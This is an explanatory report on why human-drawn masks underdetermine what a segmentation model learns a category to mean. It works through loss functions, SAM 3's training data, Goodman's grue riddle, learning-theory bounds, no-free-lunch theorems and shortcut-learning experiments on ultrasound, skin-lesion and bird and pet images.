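# What human masks leave open about a category's meaning: underdetermination in segmentation training

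## How segmentation models learn categories from human masks

A segmentation model assigns the pixels of an image to categories or objects. In a photograph of a street, for example, it marks which pixels belong to the road, which to a car and which to a person. The set of pixels it marks for one category or object is called a mask. Most models that work with named categories learn from masks that people have drawn or approved on many images. Training adjusts the model until its own masks resemble these.

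A model can become very good at reproducing human masks, but it may not have learned the category that people had in mind, such as "cat" or "road" as they understand it. Philosophers would call this a problem of underdetermination, because the evidence, here a collection of masks, fits several incompatible rules, even though one of them may be right.

### Masks, losses and scores

A mask for one category is a grid with one entry per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. For each pixel, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the pixel belongs to the category. To produce a mask, numbers above a cut-off, often 0.5, become 1 and the rest become 0.

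The loss is a single number that measures how far a prediction is from the human mask. After each batch of images, an optimization procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

The standard loss for classifying pixels is cross-entropy, which scores every pixel separately. If p is the probability the model gives that a pixel belongs to the category, the pixel's loss is −log p where the human mask has a 1 and −log(1 − p) where it has a 0. With natural logarithms, the loss for a cat pixel is about 0.11 if the model gives it 0.9 and about 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss for the image is the average over its pixels.

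Small objects cause trouble for this average. SAM 3, the segmentation model that Meta released in November 2025, usually works on images of 1008 by 1008 pixels, a little over a million in all. If an object covers 100 of them, an empty mask is right about 99.99% of the pixels, and the average barely registers that the object is missing. Dice loss avoids this by comparing the two masks as wholes. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes:

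Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Dice loss is 1 minus the Dice score, calculated during training from the model's probabilities instead of hard ones and zeros. An empty mask scores 0 however large the image is. Many teams combine Dice loss with cross-entropy. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) used Dice loss with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to pixels the model already gets right. It added separate losses for the position of each object and for whether the object matches the request.

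To grade a finished mask, researchers usually compute intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both masks contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a human mask has 100 pixels, the model's prediction also has 100, and 80 are in both. The union is 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. Dice for the same pair is 160/200 = 0.80. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank single predictions in the same order. Both reach 1 only if the masks agree at every pixel.

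Benchmarks use an IoU threshold to decide whether a prediction is correct. Carion and colleagues count a predicted object as found if its IoU with the human mask reaches the threshold, and they average the scores over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The prediction in the example would meet the four lowest thresholds and miss the other six.

If a model misses 20 pixels of the human mask, IoU does not record which ones. They might be a thin strip of fur along the cat's back or the whole tail. The pixel losses and scores all take only the human mask and the predicted mask as inputs, not the annotator's reason for including a pixel.

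### Fixed lists and open vocabularies

For a long time, dataset makers drew up the list of categories in advance. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has 80 labels. One version of ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, has 847. Cityscapes, which covers street scenes, has a short list suited to driving. A model for COCO has 80 output slots, and "cat" is the name people gave one of them, so renaming that slot "dog" would change nothing in the training.

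A model trained on a fixed list of categories cannot segment a category outside that list. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), existing models can segment frequent concepts like "person" but struggle with "the striped red umbrella". Open-vocabulary segmentation removes the list and lets the user name the category as a word or phrase at the time of use.

In SAM 3, the user supplies a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and the model returns a mask for every matching object in the image or short video. The user can also draw a box around one example, with or without a phrase. The model doesn't handle longer requests that need reasoning or a sense of order, such as "the second to last book on a shelf", on its own.

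To turn a phrase into masks, the model first converts the image and the phrase into numerical representations, using encoders that Meta had already trained on paired images and text. A further network combines these representations. The model then proposes candidate objects and scores each one for whether it matches the phrase, while a separate component estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image. A candidate's final score is the product of the two estimates, so a candidate at 0.8 in an image with a presence estimate of 0.9 ends with 0.72. In addition to the masks for individual objects, another part of the network produces a yes-or-no label for every pixel. An open vocabulary therefore changes how a user specifies the category, but training still checks a set of pixels.

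The training data is unusually large. Its high-quality portion holds 5.2 million images, 4.0 million distinct phrases and 52.3 million masks. It contains about 146 million image-phrase pairs, and in 88.5% of them nothing in the image matches the phrase, so the correct output is no mask. Many of these pairs use hard negatives, phrases that are close to the right one but don't match the image, to help teach a model where a category ends. For an image that contains a "gray Siamese cat", the pipeline might propose "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and it keeps the phrases that lead the current model to mask the Siamese by mistake. A second, synthetic dataset adds 1.4 billion masks that no person checked.

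"Human masks" is a loose description even of the high-quality portion, because a model proposes most of the masks. A verifier then accepts or rejects each one, and a further check determines whether the accepted masks cover every instance of the phrase. If they don't, people add, remove or redraw masks by hand. In the first phase, people did all of the verifying. The team then used their decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a language model that can also read images, and it took over much of the verifying. On the team's own tests, it matched or came close to human verifiers. Some of the masks were therefore approved by a model trained to imitate human judgment. This makes little difference to the question of meaning, since at best the model approves the masks that people would have approved.

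Meta released SAM 3.1, an update to the model, on March 27, 2026. It can track up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the processing speed for videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one high-end graphics processor. The task is unchanged, and Meta describes the update as a drop-in replacement. SAM 3.1 appears to be the latest version as of October 2026.

### Extension and intension

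Philosophers have long distinguished the things a term applies to from what the term means. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, defines the extension of a general term as the class of all entities the term is true of. The extension of "cat" is all the cats. To show how this differs from meaning, he gives the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and the reverse, then both terms have the same list of creatures, and someone who learned only that list would not know which organ the term was about.

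Quine calls it a commonplace to contrast extension with intension, or meaning, though in much of his essay he is sceptical about how far we can rely on the notion of meaning. For segmentation, it is enough to use a more definite sense of intension, the rule that determines what a category would apply to in every possible case, seen or unseen. Two terms are coextensive within a range of cases if they apply to exactly the same things there. They can still have different intensions, because their rules may give different results outside that range. Quine says that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are "perhaps" alike in extension. One reason to keep the "perhaps" is that a patient living on dialysis after surgeons have removed both kidneys has a heart but no kidneys.

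The distinction between extension and intension also applies to pixels. Within a set of images, the extension of "cat" is the set of pixels that belong to cats, and a complete set of correct masks records it. The intension is the rule that would give the correct mask for any possible image. A category's intended meaning is the intension that the people who set the labeling task had in mind.

Suppose two teams of annotators label the same million photographs of healthy mammals. One team masks every creature with a heart, and the other masks every creature with a kidney. If neither team makes a mistake, their masks will be identical. A model with a fixed list of categories would train the same way on either set, because the category is only a position in that list. An open-vocabulary model would receive a different phrase with each set, but how much the phrase contributes is a separate question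 from what the masks contribute.

Real training data already gives some phrases extensions that depart from their ordinary meaning. Carion and colleagues use a concept hierarchy to ensure that anything labeled "canoe" is also labeled "boat" when both categories occur in an image, as the meanings of the words require. But they also train the model with slurs as negatives, so that it marks nothing for them, and try to prevent it from marking anyone for subjective phrases such as "a smart person". Although this is a sensible safety measure, a reader who took the desired masks as a guide to the meaning of "a smart person" would conclude that there are no smart people.

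### The hope and the objection

This report examines the hope that a model trained on human masks will learn human object categories. Almost anyone can mark the people in a photograph, even though nobody has a definition of "person" that settles every case. If enough marked photographs could convey the category, engineers would not need the definition.

The consequences of misidentifying a category depend on how the model is used. In a video editor, a wrong mask spoils an effect. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) lists pixelating faces among the ready-made uses of the new models, where a missed face can expose someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Other systems use the category they recognize to control physical movement. Meta's *Canadian Start-up smartARM Uses AI to Create Intuitive Bionic Prosthetics* (2026) describes a prototype prosthetic arm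 with a camera in its palm that selects a grip to suit the object. The arm uses a different Meta vision model, DINOv2, to help recognize everyday objects from a few reference photographs. If it mistakes a glass for a spoon, the hand closes the wrong way.

The stakes are higher for "person", because people want to give machines rules that depend on the word, such as "stop for persons" or "keep this tool away from persons". Such a rule protects whatever the machine classifies as a person. The category has to include a worker under a tarpaulin and a child in a dinosaur costume, but exclude faces on billboards, since a vehicle that stops for every one of them would be impractical. A machine that acts also influences which scenes it encounters next, and some of those may be unlike anything annotators masked.

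Engineers test a model on images it did not train on, and a good result is evidence that the model has done more than memorize. But these images usually resemble the training images. SAM 3's benchmark, for example, draws on several of the same image collections as its training data. A good result is therefore evidence mainly about the training distribution, which is the range of images the training examples come from and how often each kind appears. Even on that distribution, no current model matches human masks perfectly; SAM 3 reached about 74% of the estimated human score on the main part of its benchmark. The underdetermination objection does not depend on this shortfall, and it is easiest to state for a model that matches human masks perfectly on the training distribution.

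If a model's masks match the human masks throughout the training distribution, the model applies the category to the right pixels in those images. But other rules would give the same masks on those images and different masks elsewhere, and a model that followed one of them would match the human masks just as well. The match alone therefore does not show whether the model's category is the one that the people who set the task had in mind.

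## What the training loss leaves open, shown with Goodman's grue

Suppose a team wants a model to mask cats, and every photograph in its training distribution shows a room inside a house, with no animals visible outdoors through a window. Rule A marks all cats, and Rule B marks indoor cats and outdoor dogs. Both rules mark the same pixels in every photograph. For example, when a cat and a dog share a sofa, both rules mark only the cat.

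Rules A and B give different masks for a photograph of a cat and a dog on a lawn. Say the cat covers 30,000 pixels and the dog 50,000. An annotator asked to mark cats will mark the cat's 30,000 pixels. Rule A gives the same mask, so its IoU is 1. Rule B marks the dog instead, so the overlap is 0 pixels out of a union of 80,000, and its IoU is 0. Rule B is therefore a rival rule, one that matches the intended category only on the training distribution.

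### Why the two rules have the same loss

Training aims at a low expected loss, which is the average loss over the training distribution. For a rule R, it is

L(R) = Σ D(x) × ℓ(R(x), M(x))

The sum runs over every possible image x. D(x) is the probability of drawing that image from the training distribution, R(x) is the mask the rule gives, M(x) is the human mask, and ℓ is the loss for one image, such as cross-entropy or Dice loss.

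L(A) and L(B) are equal term by term. If the distribution can produce an image x, then D(x) is above 0 and A(x) and B(x) are the same mask, so ℓ is the same for both. For any other image, such as the one of the lawn, D(x) is 0, so the image adds nothing to either sum. This holds for any loss that compares only a rule's mask with the human mask. If the rules output probabilities instead of finished masks, the argument holds only if they also agree on the probabilities.

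A held-out test cannot separate the rules either, as long as its images come from the same distribution. Both rules give the same mask on each test image, so they get the same score however many images the team collects. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as a general weakness in how engineers validate models. Many different predictors can reach nearly the same low risk (expected loss) on the training distribution. Training may not return one that behaves sensibly elsewhere, even if one exists, because the held-out test gives no reason to prefer it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, because training estimates risk from images inside the distribution and so leaves performance outside it unspecified.

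The losses would still be equal if both rules missed the same tail in the same photograph. Rule B is also just one of many rivals to rule A. A 1008 by 1008 pixel image has 2^1,016,064 possible masks, and for each mask, some rule agrees with rule A indoors and gives that mask for the lawn.

The network's design and the optimization procedure also affect which rule a model learns, so training may strongly favor rule A even though both rules have equal loss. Any such preference would have a cause other than how well rule A fits the masks.

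### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this kind of problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with emeralds instead of photographs. He invented the predicate "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

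Let t be the start of 2030, and suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Then every one of them is also grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

In Goodman's own version, a grue emerald can stay the same color forever, and whether that color is green or blue depends on whether anyone examined it before a set date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses a popular variant in which emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards.

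David Hume had already asked why past regularities should give us any reason to expect future ones. Goodman's question remains even if we assume that they do, because we still have to decide which regularities to extend. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men there are, although the two inferences have the same form. Goodman called a predicate projectible if we may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. His "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

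Grue switches colors at a date, rule B switches animals at the front door, and in both cases all the evidence comes from one side of the switch. For an engineer, rule B is the more realistic worry, because a network can often tell from the pixels whether a scene is indoors, while an emerald's appearance gives little clue to when someone first examined it. Researchers have also measured networks' reliance on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but are not what the label means.

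People may not be able to put a rival rule into words. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with adversarial examples, inputs such as slightly altered images that cause a network to make mistakes a person would not. People cannot understand some of the features behind these mistakes. If a network used features like these to find cats indoors, nobody could list in advance the scenes where its masks would be wrong.

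### What more data can fix

So far the two rules have agreed on every image the training distribution can produce. But a team has only a finite sample from that distribution, which creates a separate problem. A rule might match the human masks on every training image by luck, then fail on new images from the same distribution.

Learning theory puts a limit on this risk. Let H be the class of rules that a learner can choose from, and assume that it is finite and contains the intended rule. Count a rule as wrong on an image if its mask differs from the human mask anywhere, and let its error be the probability that it is wrong on a random image from the distribution. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives a short proof of the central result, which it credits to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant:

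1. Take a rule whose error is greater than ε. On one random image, it matches the human mask with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. On n independent images, it matches every time with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. There are at most |H| such rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The probability that at least one of them matches every time is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εn).
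4. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that makes no mistakes on the n examples has an error of at most this ε. If H contains 2^100 rules, as many as 100 bits can distinguish, and δ = 0.01, then the bound for 10,000 images is (69.3 + 4.6) / 10,000, or 0.74%. For 100,000 images, it is 0.074%.

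Real networks have far more possible settings. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each could be in any of 2^1,600,000,000 states. Even with 5.2 million training images, as in SAM 3's high-quality data, the formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 213, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A held-out test avoids this problem because the team fixes the model before the test, so there is only one rule to consider and ln|H| is 0. If that rule makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, its error rate is at most about 0.05%, with 99% confidence.

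Either way, the guarantee covers only new images from the same distribution. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* calls this the theorem's most serious drawback and compares the learning the theorem describes to preparing for an exam by working through last year's problems.

For the cat model, the gap outside the distribution therefore stays open however many indoor photographs the team collects. Rules A and B both have zero error on indoor photographs, so neither 10,000 of them nor 10 billion can eliminate either rule. One photograph of the lawn with its human mask would eliminate rule B, but it has to come from outside the indoor distribution. Other rivals would still remain, such as a rule that marks cats indoors and on lawns but dogs in the street.

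In a case between these two gaps, the distribution contains counterexamples, but they are rare. Suppose that one photograph in 1,000 shows a dog in the garden through a window. Rule B marks that dog, so its expected loss is slightly higher than rule A's. But a team that draws 1,000 photographs has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, of getting none like this. With 10,000 photographs, the probability falls to about 0.00005.

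The bound for 10,000 images and 2^100 rules was 0.74%, so it allows a rule that is wrong on 0.1% of images. The team would need about 74,000 images to lower the bound to 0.1%. Even much larger collections can lack rarer counterexamples. If a scene appears once in 10 million images, the probability that a sample of 5.2 million independent images doesn't include it is about 0.59.

Even if a photograph of this kind turns up, it may have little effect on the score. If it shows a cat of 30,000 pixels on the windowsill and a dog of 2,000 pixels in the garden, Rule B marks both and gets an IoU of 30,000/32,000, or 0.94. If Rule B matches the human masks on the other 999 photographs, its average IoU is 0.99994. The gap from a perfect score would be hard to notice among the ordinary mistakes of a real model. More images help in this case, and so does a deliberate search for rare scenes, because the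 distribution contains images on which the rules differ.

### Defining green from grue

A natural reply to Goodman is that "grue" is not a proper predicate, because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not. We could then allow induction only for predicates that don't refer to particular times or places. Goodman answered by adding a second predicate, "bleen", which swaps the two colors. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words could define our colors with them:

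| If green and blue are basic | If grue and bleen are basic |
|---|---|
| Grue: green if examined before t, otherwise blue | Green: grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen |
| Bleen: blue if examined before t, otherwise green | Blue: bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue |

These speakers need a date to define "green" and "blue". The definitions in the two columns have the same form, so form alone cannot show that "green" is the better predicate.

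The same trick works for the cat rules. Let a "catdog" be a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and a "dogcat" be a dog indoors or a cat outdoors. Rule B marks catdogs. Someone who starts with these two words has to define a cat as a catdog indoors or a dogcat outdoors, and can object that rule A is the one that changes at the front door. This is a problem for the reply from simplicity, because anyone who excludes rule B for being complicated must say which language they are using to measure complexity.

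Goodman's solution relies on how people have used predicates in the past. A predicate is entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that applies to exactly the same things, to project from past cases to new ones. "Green" has a long history of such use, and "grue" has almost none. When two conflicting hypotheses fit past cases equally well, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched predicate.

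He used this to define when a hypothesis is projectible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must be supported (it has some positive cases), unviolated (it has no counterexamples) and unexhausted (some cases are still to be checked). Every hypothesis that conflicts with it must also be overridden, so that no equally good rival remains. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the other conditions and neither overrides the other, Goodman calls both nonprojectible. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from an older one, which matters for categories that people have only recently begun to name.

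Entrenchment describes how people choose predicates, and Goodman did not offer it as proof that their choices will turn out right. Critics have found this unsatisfying. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), an early critique that Cambridge University Press has since put online, argues that the theory does not solve the riddle. Philosophers are still proposing alternatives. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that a real solution has to cover more than grue, and treats the riddle as a problem about how scientists choose among models.

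Entrenchment explains why an annotator who is shown a hundred indoor cats will also mark cats on a lawn. "Cat" has a long history in the annotator's language, unlike "catdog". A network that starts from random weights has no such history, and the loss does not supply one. Pretraining on human language and photographs might give a model something similar.

### Norton's objection

In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2004) argues that Goodman's argument proves much less than it seems to. According to Norton, it was already well known that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman added the argument that no account of induction could ever choose between the continuations, since anything it could use in favor of "green" would have an exact counterpart in favor of "grue". That argument depends on a perfect symmetry between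 the two pairs of predicates, and Norton thinks the symmetry defeats it.

In ordinary circumstances, the symmetry between the definitions in the table does not extend to emeralds themselves, which have a chemistry and a place among other gems. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including color, but are not similarly constant in grue-like properties. We can therefore infer from some green emeralds that all emeralds are green, but we cannot make the same inference for grue.

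We could try to restore the symmetry by rewriting every fact in grue-like terms. Norton replies that the result would be a second description of the same world. He imagines, for example, that every length and every duration doubles overnight while every mass halves. He sets gravity aside because it would reveal the change. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect infrared light at 275 terahertz. But every clock would also run at half speed, so every instrument would give the same reading as before.

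Someone could insist that the doubling really happened, but no fact that science can express would distinguish the two worlds. Norton therefore regards them as one world described in two systems of units. An account of induction makes no mistake if it fails to choose between two such descriptions, because both describe the same world.

This is a good reply to the claim that no method could ever favor "green". Its drawback, which Norton accepts, is that defending one inference means defending others in gemology and chemistry, because we learned by induction from other gems that gems of one type share a color. He thinks these further inferences can be defended case by case, but he leaves that defense as part of the old problem of how to choose among continuations.

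Rules A and B belong to Norton's ordinary case. One marks the cat on the lawn and the other marks the dog, so they describe different masks. Many facts also break the symmetry between cats and catdogs. Cats share an anatomy and an ancestry, and a cat that walks out the front door is still the same animal outside.

However, the formula for the expected loss includes none of these facts. Norton says that Goodman's riddle defeats any account of induction that cannot use symmetry-breaking facts. His main example is the simple rule that observing some As that are B supports "all As are B", with no restriction on what B may be. Choosing a rule by its loss on indoor masks has the same weakness. Norton's objection does not affect the equal-loss argument, because that argument relies only on the older observation that a pattern can continue in more than one way, not on the symmetry between cats and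 catdogs. Other evidence could therefore still show that rule A is the right one.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, which sound like a much stronger version of the same argument. Wolpert took them to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this reading, there is no formal reason to prefer a method that picks the model with the best test score over one that picks the worst.

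Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner finds out whether six kinds are tasty and has to predict the other two. Those two could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and both wrong in the last. If all four cases count equally, its average error is one half, the same as for guessing.

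Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that these theorems correspond to Goodman's riddle rather than to Hume's argument about induction, which researchers often say they formalize. The proof pairs every concept that a learner gets right with a twin that has the same labels on the training data and the opposite labels everywhere else. The twin corresponds to grue, and the learner loses on it whatever it gains on the original concept.

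For masks, the twin of rule A would mark cats in indoor photographs but, in outdoor ones, everything except cats. A learner that settles on rule A labels every pixel of the lawn photograph correctly if rule A is the intended rule and incorrectly if the twin is, so its average accuracy over the two cases is one half.

The result depends on giving both possibilities the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over all possible ways of labeling the unseen cases. This amounts to assuming that the past contains no information about the future, which is why no learner does better than chance.

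Masks show how strange the assumption is. If all 2^1,016,064 masks of the lawn photograph are equally likely, each pixel's label is an independent coin toss, and almost all of the masks look like random noise. No annotator marking cats would draw such a mask, so a learner's failure to predict noise is no reason to distrust its predictions for cats.

Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must first justify assuming a world that suits it, not that algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution, and find that he has not. Lauc notes that if we consider only some of the possible concepts, the theorem holds only when shuffling the labels among the inputs always produces another concept in the set. Very few sets have this property. The set of categories that annotators mark almost certainly lacks it,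 since shuffling the labels of a cat mask usually produces visual noise.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that does not assume the uniform distribution. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Each such algorithm must have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to continue patterns in some ways and not others. They add that many standard methods take both data and a class of models that someone has chosen. Learning theory can justify such a method relative to the chosen class.

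This is also why the theorems do not contradict the bound on error. The eight kinds of oatmeal have 2^8 = 256 possible labelings. If H contains all of them, six examples and δ = 0.01 give a bound of 1.69, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only when H is small compared with the number of examples, so someone must already have excluded most of the ways the pattern could continue.

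The theorems therefore give no reason to expect that a model trained on indoor cats will mark dogs on a lawn. If H contains both rules, no number of indoor masks can distinguish them. If H contains rule A but not rule B, the learner's designers excluded rule B before training.

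## Experiments in which another feature stood in for the category

The rule that marks indoor cats and outdoor dogs is invented, and only experiments can show whether real networks learn anything like it. Many of the early experiments used models that give a whole image a single label. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a segmentation model can fail to outline an organ if it relied on some other cue in training and that cue is missing. Segmentation had seemed safer because a model that has to trace an organ's outline would presumably need to use the organ itself. According to the paper, this argument shows only that a model is unlikely to produce false positives, that is, to outline organs that aren't there.

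### Measurement marks and centered lesions

During an ultrasound examination, the sonographer freezes the image and adds text and calipers, small markers that show where a measurement begins and ends. Saved images often include these marks, so when a model is trained on saved images, the training images often show organs and marks together. A model that outlines organs live has to work on images without the marks.

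Lin and colleagues trained a segmentation model on images from a set of 3,775 third-trimester scans and tested it on two versions of the test images. One version had the original marks, and the other had them removed by inpainting, which fills an area to match its surroundings. Without the marks, the Dice score fell for all four anatomical views, and for the head it fell from 77.0 to 70.9.

Inpainting may leave traces of its own, which could explain part of the drop. A further test by Lin and colleagues avoids this problem by using 110 screen recordings in which a sonographer froze the image and then added the marks. The anatomy in the frozen image stays the same, so the model's mask should too. They compared the masks from before and after using Dice, and a score of 100 would mean that the marks made no difference.

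| View | Test Dice with marks | Test Dice without marks | Frozen image, original model | Frozen image, model trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Abdomen | 82.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Femur | 93.8 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Cervix | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 97.0 |

Removing the marks from the training images as well made the masks much more stable, as the last column shows. A stable mask can still be wrong, so these scores don't measure how well the new model outlines the organs.

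The other experiment in the same work concerns a cue that nobody added to the image. In photographs of skin lesions, the lesion is usually near the center. Many segmentation networks slide small filters across the image, and part of each filter falls outside the image at the border. When a 3 by 3 filter is centered on an edge pixel, three of its nine cells have no pixel under them. Engineers usually substitute zeros for the missing pixels, which is called zero padding, so that the output is the same size as the input.

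Without padding, a filter responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. Zero padding gives pixels near the border distinctive features, and in the training images these pixels are almost always healthy skin. The network can therefore lower its loss by marking everything near the border as background.

Lin and colleagues cut the images of a public skin-lesion dataset into quarters and kept one quarter of each at random. A lesion in the middle of the original image lies at a corner of the quarter. A network trained on the uncut images did worse the farther the pixels were from the center, and it marked almost nothing at the edge as lesion. A network trained on the quarters did about equally well at every distance.

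Random cropping during training is an easy remedy, but Lin and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014 had used it. They could choose an effective remedy for each problem because they already suspected its cause, the marks in one case and the border in the other.

### Right outline, wrong animal

A network can also outline an animal well but assign it the wrong category. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) call this a label flip and measure how often it happens when categories and their surroundings are correlated in training. One of their two datasets shows landbirds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water, and the other contains COCO photographs of either cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors.

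Each training set came in two versions of about the same size. In the 50% version, all four combinations of animal and scene were equally common. In the 95% version, 95% of the landbirds were on land and 95% of the waterbirds on water, or 95% of the cats were indoors and 95% of the dogs outdoors. All test sets contained equal numbers of the four combinations, so half the test images were counterexamples to the usual pairing.

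The flip rate is the share of an animal's pixels that the model assigns to the other animal:

Flip = pixels given the wrong animal label / all pixels that belong to an animal

The model labels each remaining animal pixel either correctly or as background, which counts as a miss. Ordinary overlap scores also fall when a model flips a label, but they don't show whether it missed the object or mislabeled it.

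Achara and colleagues trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with two encoders. The encoder is the part that turns an image into features. With a ResNet-50 encoder and cross-entropy loss, the flip rate for birds rose from 5.7% in the 50% version to 12.6% in the 95% version, while missed pixels rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. If a bird covers 10,000 pixels, the network trained on the 95% version would, on average, label 8,340 correctly, label 1,260 as the wrong kind of bird and miss 400.

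They also tried three changes to the training. One added Dice loss. Another, Group DRO, gave extra weight to the combinations of animal and scene with the highest loss. The third, a form of CutMix, altered the background but not the animal. The table gives the flip rates, in percent, for the 50% and 95% versions.

| Encoder and training | Birds, 50% → 95% | Cats and dogs, 50% → 95% |
|---|---|---|
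| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 5.7 → 12.6 | 8.4 → 11.6 |
| ResNet-50, with Dice loss | 5.3 → 11.7 | 7.5 → 10.1 |
| ResNet-50, Group DRO | 5.4 → 11.7 | 7.4 → 9.9 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 5.1 → 11.7 | 14.9 → 11.1 |
| MiT-B2, cross-entropy | 6.1 → 10.0 | 2.5 → 3.3 |
| MiT-B2, with Dice loss | 3.6 → 10.0 | 5.3 → 4.5 |
| MiT-B2, Group DRO | 4.5 → 11.5 | 3.0 → 5.3 |
| MiT-B2, CutMix | 3.9 → 10.0 | 3.0 → 7.7 |

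For birds, the flip rate rose in all eight settings, and none of the three changes brought it close to its level in the 50% version. The rate for cats and dogs fell in two of the eight settings, although in one of them the rate for the 50% version was unusually high. The table has one value per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

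MiT-B2, the stronger encoder, flipped far fewer cat and dog pixels than ResNet-50. With cross-entropy on the 95% version, its flip rate was 3.3%, compared with 11.6% for ResNet-50. Its advantage was much smaller on birds. The experiments were also small, with about 2,500 training images of birds and 1,700 of cats and dogs, so they provide little evidence about a model trained on millions of images.

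The 95% version was meant as a stress test, but a team that trains on COCO's cats and dogs without rebalancing them gets a correlation between animal and setting that is almost as strong. Among the COCO images that Achara and colleagues retained before balancing, 71% of the cat images were indoors and 5% outdoors, while 88% of the dog images were outdoors and 5% indoors. The rest had no clear setting. Excluding those, about 94% of the cats were indoors and 94% of the dogs outdoors. The indoor and outdoor labels came from COCO's annotations of the surroundings and agreed with a manual check in 196 of 198 clear cases.

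Achara and colleagues also tried to find out where in the image the misleading information came from. They used the human masks to cover part of each test image with a uniform average color. In one probe they covered the background, so the network could use only the animal, and in the other they covered the animal and left the background.

The flip rate was higher for networks trained on the 95% version than for those trained on the 50% version. The difference was largest when only the background was visible, as we would expect if the stronger correlation made the networks rely more on the scene. It was smaller when only the animal was visible, though the effect was clearer for birds. The correlation therefore also seems to have changed how the networks processed the birds themselves. If so, removing the background when the model is in use would not completely undo what it had learned in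 training.

A weakness of the background probe is that a bird covered in one color is still a bird-shaped patch, which may be why the networks still located the birds well. With cats and dogs, the networks sometimes marked everything as background, which left no animal pixels to flip. Achara and colleagues therefore put little weight on that result.

### What a few counterexamples change

If a network labeled birds only by their background, it would be wrong on every counterexample and would flip about half the bird pixels in a balanced test. The highest flip rate for birds was 12.6%. The networks therefore used the background as one cue among several.

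The training labels also excluded a rule based only on the scene. The 95% version of the bird data had 1,167 images of each common combination of bird and background and 62 of each rare one. A rule based on the background gives the wrong label for 124 of these 2,458 images (5.0%), while a rule based on the bird makes no mistakes. The cat and dog data had 42 counterexamples of each kind. The intended rule had the lower loss in both cases, so the extra flips are evidence of the learner's inductive bias.

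Strict underdetermination requires a training distribution with no counterexamples, so that both rules have the same expected loss. The lesion photographs came close, but a few lesions may have reached the border.

A team with 62 landbirds on water can give those examples more weight or look for more like them, as SAM 3's pipeline does with hard negatives for phrases. The team can't reweight such examples if the training distribution has none.

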